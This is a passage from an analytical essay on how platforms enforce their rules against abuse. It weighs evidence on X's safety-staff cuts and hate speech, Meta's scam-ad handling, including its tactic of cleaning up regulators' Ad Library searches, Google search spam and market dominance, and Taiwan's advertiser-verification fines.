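The 30% fall was uneven across roles. X lost only 13% of its moderators, counting both employees and contractors. If the total includes all moderators and engineers and counts nobody twice, the number of trust and safety staff who were neither fell by 59%, from 1,063 to 438. The number of moderators per safety engineer rose from about 10 before the purchase to 43 after it.

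When a moderator leaves, the company loses the reviews that person would have done. Safety engineers build and update the tools that scan every post, so losing engineers can affect far more posts. Suppose users post 100,000 violations a day. Automated tools catch 90,000 and moderators catch 6,000 of the rest, so 4,000 get through. If 13% of the moderators leave, about 4,800 get through. If all the moderators stay but the tools become outdated and catch only 85,000, then 9,000 get through.

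The damage from losing engineers can also take longer to appear. The tools they built keep running after they leave, and still catch the kinds of abuse they were already able to detect. They start to fail when abusers change their spelling, images or accounts and nobody updates the tools. A measurement taken a month after the layoffs could therefore look reassuring.

This argument is based on how such systems generally work, and X has not published the catch rates that would show whether its own tools got worse. Fifty-five engineers may be enough to maintain what 279 built, especially if some of the others were working on products that never launched.

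### Hate speech before and after the purchase

*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) tracked English-language hate speech on X from January 2022 to June 2023. The team collected posts from five random five-minute periods each day through X's data feed for researchers, and kept any that contained a word from a list of slurs. Perspective, a Google classifier, then scored each post for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the team discarded posts that scored below 0.7, along with sexually explicit ones. When the researchers read 100 random posts from before this filtering, 44 were clearly hateful, compared with 91 of 100 afterwards. Most of the remaining mistakes were posts that objected to a slur, posts by members of the targeted group who had reclaimed it, or pornography.

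The estimated weekly number of hateful posts rose from 2,179 before the purchase to 3,246 after it, an increase of about 50%. The team scaled these figures up from 25 minutes of posts a day, which yielded only about 38 hateful posts a week before the purchase and 56 after. The estimates work better as an index of hate speech than as a full count, because the method misses coded language, other languages and anything without a listed slur.

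People were also posting slightly more in general. Posts containing the common words "thing", "any" or "tell" rose by 8%, so hate speech grew by about 38% relative to overall activity. The increase in hateful posts falls from 50% to 44% after excluding one week in April 2023, when there was a backlash against a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman.

Weekly posts with transphobic slurs more than tripled, from 115 to 418. Racist posts rose by 42% and homophobic posts by about a third, although the homophobic increase was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that used a different classifier and left out reposts.

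Likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, from 4,158 a week to 7,066, though the paper's abstract overstates this as a doubling. Likes on ordinary posts rose less, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. It reports 4% in one place and 24% in another, while its weekly totals imply 32%. Reposts of hateful posts did not clearly change.

By contrast, Musk said in December 2022 that views of hate speech were continuing to fall. X told eSafety that it had labelled more than 700,000 posts as hateful, and that these got 81% less reach than a "healthy post". The 81% figure could be true even if people were seeing more hate overall, because it covers only the posts that X labelled and does not compare them with earlier hateful posts.

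Hickey and colleagues couldn't test Musk's claim directly because they had no view counts from before the purchase. They used likes instead, since posts with more views tend to get more likes. The average hateful post got 2.4 likes before the purchase and 2.7 after. If X had become much better at hiding hateful posts, the average would probably have fallen.

Musk had also promised to "defeat the spam bots or die trying". The researchers looked for groups of accounts that used the same hashtags in the same order, reposted the same material or posted at the same times. Each method found roughly 4,000 accounts, and in each case the amount they posted did not change significantly. Posts with tags for cryptocurrencies and stocks, which spammers often use, had been declining before the purchase and rose afterwards. A random sample of accounts looked more bot-like after the purchase, but a sample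 weighted towards active accounts showed no clear change. The study gives good reason to doubt that Musk defeated the bots, but only weak evidence that their numbers grew.

### Did the staff cuts cause the increase?

Hickey and colleagues warn that they cannot establish what caused any of this. Hate speech began to rise shortly before Musk bought the company, while the old staff were still there. Some users may have been anticipating the looser moderation that Musk had promised. American midterm elections followed within weeks and probably brought more hateful posts too.

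X made several other changes at about the same time as it cut its staff. It reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, including 194 that had been banned for hateful conduct. eSafety understands that the 6,103 accounts were in Australia alone, and press reports put the worldwide total at 62,000. X gave the returning users no extra scrutiny, and they could have posted more hate even if the company had kept every moderator.

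In April 2023 X also loosened its rules, deleting protections for transgender people from its policy on hateful conduct. That change, rather than weaker enforcement, may explain some of the later transphobic posts, but it came too late to explain the initial rise.

X's recommendation system, which chooses what people see, was changing too. Under a policy it called "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach", X began showing some hateful posts to fewer people instead of removing them. Researchers would then find more hateful posts on the site even if users saw fewer of them. X told eSafety that it did not test its recommendation system to reduce the risk of amplifying hate.

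Finally, the mix of users changed as some people moved to rivals such as Mastodon and Bluesky. Many advertisers left as well. If the users who stayed were more comfortable with hateful posts, they may have written and liked more of them and reported fewer.

In eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, called the combination of staff cuts and returning offenders "a bit of a perfect storm". She may well be right that the two together made X less safe. But because they coincided, it is very hard to tell how much the staff cuts contributed, which another company would want to know before cutting its own staff.

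A convincing study would compare similar parts of a platform that lost staff at different times. Suppose a company laid off its Spanish-language safety team in March and its Portuguese-language team in September. Between those dates, the effect of the Spanish layoffs would be:

effect = (change in abuse seen in Spanish) − (change in abuse seen in Portuguese)

If the share of views going to abusive posts rose by 0.5 percentage points in Spanish and 0.2 in Portuguese, the estimated effect would be 0.3 points. A new recommendation system or a rule change would affect both languages, so subtracting the Portuguese increase would largely remove its effect. The estimate is valid only if abuse in the two languages was moving in parallel before March and no separate event, such as an election in Spain, affected only one of them. It also requires that the company didn't choose the Spanish team because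 it expected abuse there to fall.

The study's raters would need to apply one fixed set of rules without knowing when each post appeared, and to see removed posts as well as those that stayed up. A company could get an even clearer answer by randomly sending some user reports to a smaller team. The layoffs at X came close together and reached almost every group that eSafety asked about, so they don't allow this kind of comparison.

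### Layoffs and ignored reports at Meta

A leaked planning document for the first half of 2023, described in the stories that The Pulitzer Prizes reprint, shows that Meta had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' concerns about the misuse of their brands. Meta was also putting so much into virtual reality and AI that it ordered safety staff to limit their use of its computers and "keep the lights on". Such a limit can weaken detection even when nobody loses a job, and it would not appear in staffing figures like those X gave to eSafety.

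In the same year, Meta estimated that it mishandled 96% of valid reports about scam messages. It hoped to reduce that share to 75%, which would still have meant mishandling about 75,000 valid reports a week.

In one case that Reuters described, a hacker took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. The recruiter estimated that she and her friends sent Meta more than 100 reports. The account stayed up for over a month, and a former army officer who trusted her lost C$40,000.

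This evidence doesn't show that the layoffs caused Meta to ignore the reports. The documents give no comparable figure from before the layoffs, and a 2022 document already cited a "lack of investment" in automated scam detection. Stone, Meta's spokesperson, acknowledged the layoffs but said the company had substantially increased the number of staff working on scam advertising in recent years. He may be right, since Meta could have added staff to work on scam ads while neglecting scam messages. Reuters printed no staff numbers that would confirm or refute his claim.

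### What safety workers say

*The end of trust and safety?* (Moran et al., 2025) reports interviews with people who work in the field about the layoffs, reorganisations and political attacks they had been through. *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* (Jackson, 2025) gives the number of interviewees as 20. One interviewee suspected that some companies were testing "the boundaries of how little moderation they can do". Others still believed that their work paid for itself, because big brands won't advertise next to white supremacist posts.

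Other research with safety workers reached similar conclusions. *Trust and Safety*, another interview study, found that safety staff lack the visibility, resources and authority to do their jobs properly. Blackwell ran workshops with 33 professionals from companies and civil society and found chronic underinvestment in user safety. These studies involved small groups of people who care about the work, and many have watched colleagues lose their jobs, so they may be gloomier than the facts justify.

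Staffing figures leave out some losses, such as a team's influence over decisions. Jackson recalls that in 2020, when many Facebook employees wanted the company to act on a post by President Donald Trump, Mark Zuckerberg told Trump, "I have a staff problem." Two years later, many of those employees had been laid off. Safety staff enforce the rules, but they also object when executives want to bend them. Software that takes over their reviewing does not replace those objections.

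### Can AI do the work instead?

Companies now often say they are replacing people with something better. Automated systems can check far more posts than people can, don't get tired, and spare moderators from looking at violence and child abuse all day.

*TikTok Slashes Trust And Safety Team* (Ascott, 2025) reports that TikTok began laying off trust and safety staff around the world in February 2025. TikTok's chief executive had earlier pledged under oath to spend more than $2 billion on trust and safety, a promise the company could keep with fewer people by spending the money on technology. TikTok has since announced hundreds more moderator layoffs as part of its move to AI, according to *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor* (TRT Haber). Some of the workers it fired are fighting back, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour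 of AI* (Elton, 2026).

AI only partly explains some cuts to safety staff. Israel (2026) reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that cuts in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers, while the platforms moved some of the work elsewhere. Moving a job to another country may save money without reducing the number of moderators, but the new team may know less about local slang and politics.

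Meta has publicly gone furthest in moving review to AI. It wants AI to handle more than 90% of the review workload for certain types of content by the end of 2026, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The remaining cases may be the hardest and take the longest, so this doesn't mean Meta will cut 90% of its reviewers, though some headlines suggested it would. The plan covers ads as well as ordinary posts, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026), so it will also affect how Meta detects scam ads.

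The best evidence in favour of Meta's shift to AI moderation is the company's own tests, in which AI made fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found more violations. Meta employees gave the Guardian a much worse account in November 2026. They described teams that had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to a Guardian passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). Dupré reports that they also said the AI misses nuance, particularly outside English, and that users find it harder to get wrong decisions reversed. Most of these complaints are about Meta removing posts that should have stayed up, which is bad enforcement rather than enforcement decay.

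Both accounts could be accurate, because Meta's figure of 13% fewer mistakes is an average. Suppose people made mistakes equally often in every language. If AI made 20% fewer mistakes in languages that account for 90% of the work, and 50% more in the others, the total would still fall by 13%. Meta could answer much of the criticism by publishing its results for each language and type of abuse, with missed violations and wrongful removals counted separately.

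X kept most of its moderators but lost most of its safety engineers, while Meta is relying on its technology to replace moderators. Meta's approach seems more promising, provided it keeps enough engineers to update the tools and enough skilled reviewers to check them. A company can only know that its AI makes fewer mistakes than people if it can compare both with the answers of someone it trusts. If Meta lets too many of its best reviewers go, it may not notice when the AI gets worse.

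## Does market dominance let a platform neglect abuse?

Users and advertisers can punish weak enforcement by leaving, but only if they have somewhere better to go. Critics of big platforms therefore often blame weak enforcement on market dominance. Google Search is a good test of this idea because a US court has ruled that Google is a monopolist and researchers have measured how much spam its results contain.

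### The argument step by step

People don't pay money to search the web or use a social network, but they do give up time, attention and personal data. If search results get worse and people still see as many ads, they give up the same amount and get less in return. Economists therefore treat a fall in quality as a hidden price rise.

Keeping out spam, scams and harassment is part of a platform's quality. A company with strong rivals cannot let quality fall for long, because its users leave. A dominant company can let abuse grow without losing much income if its users have no good alternative or stay out of habit.

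Let N be the number of users, m the yearly revenue from each, and d the share who would leave if the company enforced its rules less. A cut that saves S a year is profitable when

S > d × N × m

Suppose a platform earns $40 a year from each of 100 million users and could save $50 million a year by cutting enforcement. If 3% of users left as a result, the platform would lose $120 million in revenue. If only 0.5% left, it would lose $20 million and come out $30 million ahead. Dominance matters because it lowers the share of users who would leave.

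But d can be low in a competitive market too. People leave only over abuse they notice, and someone choosing between two social networks can't easily tell which one has more scams. The formula also omits motives for enforcing the rules other than this year's revenue, such as professional pride or fear of a future rival.

### What the court found about Google

In August 2024, US federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general web search and in the text ads shown with search results. Google handled about 90% of American searches and paid Apple and other companies billions of dollars a year to make it their default search engine. Google has appealed.

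Mehta's opinion supports the argument's claim that users don't leave. In 2020, Google concluded from an internal study that it would not lose search revenue if it made its search results significantly worse. Mehta took this as a sign of monopoly power, since a company with strong rivals would expect to lose money if its results got worse.

The study shows that Google could neglect quality, but it doesn't show that Google chose to tolerate spam. A company might run such a study just to learn what quality is worth to it. The same opinion calls Google the industry's highest quality search engine. Revenue is also a poor measure of user satisfaction, because someone who gets bad results may search again and see more ads. Trust can take years to wear away, which such a study could easily miss.

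The court did find that Google had let quality decline for advertisers. Slides from the case, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, quote two examples from the opinion. Google gave advertisers less information about the searches that led people to their ads, and it stopped letting them opt out of keyword matching, which shows ads for searches similar to the words an advertiser picked. Google had also profitably raised the price of text ads "substantially above the competitive level". These findings don't concern abuse, but they suggest that advertisers could not easily leave Google either, and so might also stay if enforcement weakened.

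### Search spam on Google and its smaller rivals

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, tested how well search engines kept out spam. They ran 7,392 product searches, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", first in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. Each time, they saved the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. For comparison, they also ran the searches on ChatNoir, a basic search engine built for research that matches words in a fixed collection of popular web pages.

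The team counted pages with affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when readers click on them or buy something. Many honest reviewers use these links, but the links also reward people for churning out junk. Two of the researchers then sorted the sites that appeared most often by hand. They labeled sites "spam" if they had product lists that looked machine-made and no real editorial content, and "review farms" if they mass-produced low-effort reviews alongside some superficial articles.

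| | Google (via Startpage) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result pages with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Frequent sites that were spam | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |
| Frequent sites that were review farms | 16% | 15% | 15% | 10% |

Only about 2% of pages in the wider web collection had affiliate links. Product searches would return a higher share of such pages even without manipulation, but on Google and Bing the pages with the most affiliate links also tended to rank highest.

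Google's ranking updates helped for a while. Several spam sites disappeared from the results altogether after the updates of August and September 2022, but pages full of affiliate links slowly climbed back between later updates. Bevendorff and colleagues thought search engines were most likely alternately gaining and losing ground against spammers, rather than steadily winning or losing. This looks more like attackers adapting than like enforcement decay, but the researchers had no access to Google's internal decisions and cannot rule decay out.

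The study's title led to some misleading headlines, such as 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find*. Barry Schwartz of Search Engine Roundtable questioned a similar headline at Mashable, noting that the researchers had found some improvement at Google. Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* reported that improvement and the researchers' view that search engines seem to be losing the wider contest.

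The headlines overstate the study, which found less affiliate spam on Google at the end of the year than at the start. The study also covered only one year, so it cannot show whether Google is worse than it was a decade ago, and it looked at product reviews, which attract unusually large amounts of spam. Google scored worse than ChatNoir, but that does not show decline either, because spammers design their pages to fool Google and have little reason to target a research tool. The headlines do have some support, since the wording of pages became more repetitive on all the search engines, which suggests that the writing was getting worse even as the crudest spam receded. Some of that may reflect changes in the web itself rather than in how Google ranks it.

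The comparison with Bing matters more for the argument about dominance. Google had about 90% of the market and was the spammers' main target, yet it let through less spam than Bing. DuckDuckGo adds little independent evidence, because its results were extremely similar to Bing's.

One explanation is that fighting spam has large fixed costs. Suppose a good anti-spam team costs $100 million a year. A search engine that handles 90 billion searches pays about a tenth of a cent per search, while one that handles 5 billion pays 2 cents. A large search engine also gets more clicks, which help it identify pages that disappoint people. Microsoft can afford such a team for Bing, but it would still earn less than Google from the same investment. Smaller companies without a rich owner may be unable to afford one.

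Bing may benefit from Google's enforcement. Between February and August 2023, the number of affiliate links on Bing's most link-heavy results fell by almost 70%. Bevendorff and colleagues could not tell whether Bing had cracked down or Google's updates had driven spam sites off the web. If Google's updates were the cause, weaker enforcement by Google would also expose its rivals' users to more spam.

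These measurements are out of date because they ended before Google introduced tougher spam rules in 2024 and before much of the growth in AI-written web pages. Google still acts against spam. It finished an update on August 21, 2026, after just over two days, and the search consultancy GSQi reports that some sites suffered huge drops, including in Google's AI-written answers. But a list of sites that fell doesn't show how much spam is left. Repeating the 7,392 searches with the same definitions of spam would give a much better estimate.

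### Google, Meta and X

Meta's own internal review found that it was harder for scammers to advertise on Google than on Meta's platforms. This is evidence against dominance being the main cause of weak enforcement, because Google should then be among the worst offenders.

In November 2025, another federal judge ruled that Meta did not have a monopoly in social networking, because it competes with TikTok and YouTube. Yet Google, which a court did call a monopolist, seems to have been stricter about scam ads. Meta may still have had more freedom to neglect abuse than the ruling suggests, because people find it hard to leave a network where their friends are. But Google also had a great deal of freedom and used it differently. Choices such as Meta's revenue guardrail therefore explain more of the difference in enforcement than market share does.

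The comparison is limited because Meta's staff were judging a rival from outside, and neither they nor the consultants Meta hired are known to have measured what share of the ads people saw on each service were scams. The services also work differently. A scammer on Google Search mostly has to wait for a relevant search, whereas Facebook can show a scam to people who were not looking for anything.

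X is also hard to explain by market dominance, but for the opposite reason. It was never dominant in advertising, so brands could easily move their money to Meta, Google or TikTok, and many did. Musk said in July 2023 that X's advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Twitter had earned about $4.5 billion from advertising in 2021, so the loss was probably more than $2 billion a year.

X saved far less by cutting safety staff than it lost in revenue. It shed 1,213 trust and safety workers between October 2022 and May 2023. Even if each had cost $200,000 a year, a high estimate given how many were contractors, the company saved about $240 million a year. Advertisers had other reasons to leave, including Musk's own posts, but if the safety cuts caused even an eighth of the lost revenue, they cost X more than they saved.

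A company focused on profit would probably have rebuilt the safety team. In January 2024, X said it would hire 100 moderators in Texas, about one for every twelve safety workers it had lost. That August it sued an advertisers' association and several brands, accusing them of an illegal boycott. Musk had taken the company private, so no outside shareholders could force him out. He had also said before the purchase that he did not care about the economics, and losing customers puts little pressure on an owner who doesn't mind losing money.

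### When fighting spam draws a competition complaint

Bevendorff and colleagues found that magazines were the most common type of site to newly enter Google's top results, and took this as a hint that adding a low-quality review section to a respected publication was lucrative. Marketers call one version of this "parasite SEO" (search engine optimisation). An outside company publishes pages on a trusted website so that they rank higher than they would on their own. ITIF's *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) gives the example of a reputable medical site that hosts a page promoting online casinos.

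Google banned the practice in March 2024 under a policy on "site reputation abuse", and widened it that November. If a Google reviewer found a violation, Google could demote that section of the site in its results, a penalty it calls a manual action. Publishers objected that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are a normal source of income, and that a demotion could remove such a section from search almost overnight, according to The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (2026).

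The German media company ActMeraki complained about the policy in April 2025, The Current reports. In November the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which puts extra duties on the largest platforms. The Commission wanted to know whether Google was treating publishers on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025). Google called the investigation misguided and said a German court had dismissed a similar claim. But breaching the DMA can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide yearly revenue, and by May 2026 Google had offered to change the policy, according to Reuters' *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026).

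The change took effect on August 30. Under Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual actions for site reputation abuse no longer affect what people see in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein), but they still apply everywhere else. Google said it was concerned about "weakening" the policy (Crofts, *Google changes spam-site policy to address EU concerns*, 2026). The Commission welcomed what it called the repeal of a policy that "unfairly penalised publishers" and said it would monitor what replaced it (Reuters, *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*, 2026).

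Both sides have a point. Parasite SEO is real, and the site it appears on gives readers a false reason to trust it. But honest and dishonest review sections can look alike. When Bevendorff and colleagues sorted sites by hand, they disagreed seven times about whether a site was a magazine or a review farm. Google also sells ads on product searches, so it profits if advertisers have to pay for visitors who used to come through publishers' reviews. We can't tell whether the policy was too harsh without knowing how many of the sections Google demoted were legitimate, and neither Google's announcement nor the Commission's reported response gave a figure.

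Wrongly penalizing a publisher does more harm when the platform is dominant. If ten search engines had equal shares of the market, a publisher wrongly demoted by one would lose at most about a tenth of its search visitors. When Google makes the same mistake, the publisher can lose nearly all of them. Dominance therefore strengthens the case for limiting a platform's power to punish, even though it may also leave users less able to make the platform fight abuse.

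In Europe, Google has kept the written rule but removed the main penalty, which is a publicly announced cut in enforcement rather than a loosening of policy. The change may not let much more spam through. Google says it may separate an offending section from the rest of a site so that "over time" it ranks on its own. A casino page on a medical site would probably fall in the rankings anyway once it no longer benefited from the rest of the site. The Next Web also notes that the change covers only manual penalties and that automated systems do most of the ranking.

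Researchers could use the split between regions to measure what a penalty achieves. Munich is in the European Economic Area and Zurich isn't, but people in both cities search in German. They could run the same searches from each city over several months and see whether parasite pages become more common in Munich than in Zurich. Ideally, they would also have results from before August 30, because the two cities may have had different amounts of spam to begin with.

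### Can competition weaken enforcement?

Competition helps enforcement when the people who suffer from abuse notice it and can move elsewhere. It can weaken enforcement when strict rules mainly drive away paying customers. For example, even honest advertisers may prefer a platform that lets them start selling today over one that verifies them first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two platforms each earn $100 million a year from honest advertisers. A platform that does not verify advertisers earns another $10 million from scams. If only one platform verifies, $15 million of honest business moves to the other to avoid the delay verification causes. Scams also make people distrust all online advertising, as Leathern warned, so each platform that lets them in costs itself and the other platform $10 million each. The table shows what one platform earns.

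| | Rival verifies | Rival does not verify |
|---|---|---|
| Platform verifies | $100 million | $75 million |
| Platform does not verify | $115 million | $90 million |

Whatever its rival does, each platform earns $15 million more by not verifying. If neither verifies, each earns $90 million instead of the $100 million it would have earned if both had. In this example, competition weakens enforcement. A single company that owned both platforms would verify on both, because it would bear the full cost of the distrust and have no rival to lose advertisers to.

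The result depends on the numbers. If scams earned the platforms more or caused less distrust, even a monopolist would let them in. Competition could also push platforms towards verification if users knew which platform was safer and moved to it.

There is some evidence that competition discourages a platform from cleaning up alone. In the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people moved some of their time to unfiltered sites. But the experiment was about rude posts, not fraud, and it does not show that any company has weakened its rules to keep up with a rival. Google's identity checks also fit the theory, since advertisers can hardly avoid Google and it can inconvenience them without losing many of them, though it may have had other reasons for the checks.

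Dominance therefore better explains how a company can get away with weak enforcement than why it would choose it. Google's 2020 study is strong evidence that a dominant company can let quality fall without losing revenue. Dominance does not explain why Google seems to have been stricter than Meta, or why X cut its safety staff when its customers were free to leave. Breaking up a dominant platform might make the new companies more responsive to visible abuse such as search spam. But it could worsen enforcement against scams, which victims often recognise too late, unless all the new companies had to verify their advertisers.

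## Which outside pressures strengthen enforcement, and which weaken it?

In 2024 Taiwan ordered the major social media platforms to verify all their advertisers, so none of them could win business by skipping the checks. Meta complied there, but it has avoided verifying all its advertisers elsewhere. Other regulators have been easier to stall. In the United States, political pressure has led companies to enforce some of their rules less.

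### Taiwan's fine for each scam ad

Taiwan first tried a narrower rule. In 2023, after a sharp rise in investment scam ads, it passed a law ordering platforms to verify anyone who advertised financial products, according to a December 2025 Reuters story reprinted by Carrier Management. Regulators also told Meta to respond to fraud reports within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time and got it, but over the following months it did not deal with the problem to the government's satisfaction.

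Taiwan's regulators then gave Meta a deadline to verify all its advertisers and threatened to fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam ad it ran. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

A rough calculation shows why. Meta estimated that about 18% of its advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke its rules against false advertising or banned products. That implies total sales of about $1.9 billion. If Meta kept 40% of this as profit, it would earn $760 million a year. About 4,200 fines would cancel that profit, and Meta would reach that number in a year by running 12 unverified scam ads a day.

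A fine for each ad also continues to deter the company after it has paid the first one, because every further scam ad costs another $180,000. But this only works if the government can find the ads. Taiwan built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform and opened a portal where citizens could report fraud. In 2025 it fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations. The low number could mean that Meta complied well or that the government missed many scam ads.

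There is some independent evidence that Meta complied. When Horwitz bought test ads for a fake investment scheme in November 2025, Meta's system blocked them in Taiwan and in Singapore, which also requires verification, according to the account reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes. The same ads ran in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil.

### Did scam ads fall by 29% or by 96%?

In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in places that required it. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that stricter rules had cut investment scam ads by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94% over the past year.

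Both claims could be true, because they are based on different measurements. Meta estimated the immediate effect of verification on scam ads in general. The ministry looked at two types of scam that it had particularly targeted, after a year in which it had also scanned ads, collected reports from citizens and worked with companies to detect fraud. Some scammers may also have switched from fake investments to other scams, such as fake shops, which would lower the ministry's numbers more than the total.

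Identity checks alone probably could not have achieved a 96% reduction. Meta found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If this refers to the total amount, blocking every unverified advertiser would have cut the problem by at most 67%. The real effect would be smaller, since some fraudsters pass the checks with fake documents. Investment scammers may be less willing than others to show identification, but much of the reduction the ministry reported probably came from its other measures and from Meta's fear of fines.

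Neither source is neutral. The ministry was defending its own policy, and Reuters does not explain how the ministry counted the ads. Meta opposed compulsory verification, but its staff produced the 29% estimate for internal use and had less reason to skew it. The 29% estimate is the better guide to the effect of verification alone.

### Where the blocked ads went

Many scammers advertise in several countries at once and let Meta's algorithms divide their budget among those countries. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often to people elsewhere. An internal document from March 2025 noted that revenue "was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that this "would go for harm as well."

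Suppose a scammer spends $1,000 a day on ads, split equally among Taiwan and nine other countries. If Taiwan blocks the ads, Meta's ad system can spend about $111 a day in each of the other countries instead of $100. The scam disappears from Taiwan, but Meta still earns $1,000 and about as many people see the ads as before. This is why Carrier Management's reprint describes the cost of such laws to Meta as small.

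Some scams are harder to move to other countries. A scam that uses a Taiwanese celebrity and is written for local readers will have few victims in Brazil. Reuters gives no figure for how much of the fraud moved, so the net worldwide benefit of Taiwan's law is unknown. Displacement can also mislead researchers who use a neighbouring country as a comparison. If the law caused scam ads to fall by 29% in Taiwan and rise by 5% next door, a simple comparison would put the improvement at 34 points.

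Meta's staff concluded that unless the company verified advertisers everywhere, it would be moving scams to other countries more than fighting them. In briefing notes for Zuckerberg, they warned that the countries receiving the displaced fraud were likely to crack down too. Reuters could not establish whether he saw the notes. If the staff were right, each country that requires verification gives the others a stronger reason to require it too.

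### Meta's "reactive only" stance

Meta could introduce verification for all advertisers in any country in less than six weeks, according to its internal documents. It estimated the cost at about $2 billion and thought it could lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking advertisers who remained unverified. On its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that would be $7.9 billion a year. Some of this would come from honest businesses that didn't want to go through the checks. Managers also worried about sales of Meta's paid verification badges, which cost businesses up to $349.99 a month.

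Meta knew verification would help. In 2022 it found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products, though Stone said Meta routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they open. Google had begun verifying all its advertisers in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had covered more than 90% of them. Meta got 55% of its 2024 advertising revenue from verified sources, and Stone said the share had reached 70% by the end of 2025.

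Meta came close to verifying everyone voluntarily. A strategy document from November 2024 proposed announcing this as a goal, partly because it would help in negotiations with lawmakers and let Meta "set our own definitions of verification". Policy staff planned the announcement for the first half of 2025, postponed it to the second half and then cancelled it. A document noted that leadership had changed its mind but gave no reason. Cost is the obvious explanation, but the documents do not confirm it.

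Meta instead adopted what it called a "reactive only" stance, accepting universal verification only where the law required it. An internal playbook set out how to delay such laws. About a year before it expected a new rule, Meta would promise a voluntary scheme and ask for time to let it work. Six months later it would verify "new and risky" advertisers. If the government still made verification compulsory, Meta would ask for an extension.

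In Hong Kong, Meta's staff helped regulators draft a voluntary anti-scam charter, and the regulators dropped wording that would have forced platforms to verify financial advertisers. A Meta lobbyist told colleagues that the final text "does not introduce new commitments". The regulators said they had no authority to impose verification themselves, so Meta may have claimed too much credit for the change.

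Stone denied that Meta tries to stall or weaken regulation. He called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it works best alongside "higher-impact tools". Meta's estimate of a 29% cut partly supports him, since most scam ads remained. But a 29% cut in every country, where the ads couldn't move to another market, would still spare people more than 4 billion of Meta's estimated 15 billion higher-risk scam ads a day.

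Governments could also give Meta a reason to verify advertisers, without requiring it, by making the company liable for its users' scam losses. One internal analysis found that such liability in Europe and Britain could cost Meta up to $9.3 billion. Universal verification would cost about $9.9 billion in the first year, if Meta's highest estimate of lost revenue is right, and less after that. Meta might then choose to verify its advertisers to save money, and it would also gain from catching the scammers who passed the checks.

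### How Meta cleaned up regulators' searches

In 2024 Japanese regulators were angry about a flood of obvious scam ads, many with AI-made celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify all its advertisers. Its staff realised that the regulators were judging the company by searching the Ad Library, the public database of Facebook and Instagram ads. One document called these searches a "simple test" of how well Meta was tackling scams.

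Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They called this managing the "prevalence perception" of scams, and aimed to make the ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". In the last week of the effort they found fewer than 100 scam ads, with none on the last four days. A prominent member of Japan's ruling party said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not require verification.

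Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He added that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer across the whole platform. The first point is fair, because nobody can lose money to a deleted ad. The second holds only if Meta treats the ads that regulators search for like all the others. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches find 600 of them. If Meta deletes only those 600, the regulators see scams fall by 100%, while the true number falls by 6%.

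Sandeep Abraham, who used to investigate fraud at Meta, called the tactic "regulatory theater". The company later used it in other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, and built what one document called a "vast keyword list by country" to imitate the searches that regulators were likely to run. It also changed its ad library so that searches showed only active ads by default, and Meta rechecked any ad that appeared in a search. Because the rechecks helped remove scams, search results became a poor measure of how many there were.

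Regulators can make it harder for Meta to clean up only the ads they check if they keep their searches secret and change them often. Unusual queries can find a lot, as when the Oversight Board searched for "Plinko app" and turned up more than 3,900 active ads. A better method is to sample from the ads people were shown, so that Meta cannot know which ones to clean up.

### Political attacks and Meta's January 2025 changes

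Political pressure can also weaken enforcement. American conservatives spent years accusing platforms of bias and censorship, and pressured them with lawsuits, congressional inquiries and threats against executives. Jackson thinks the accusations had little evidence behind them but the campaign succeeded. In his account, technology executives either gave in after the 2024 election or took the chance to align themselves with the incoming Trump administration.

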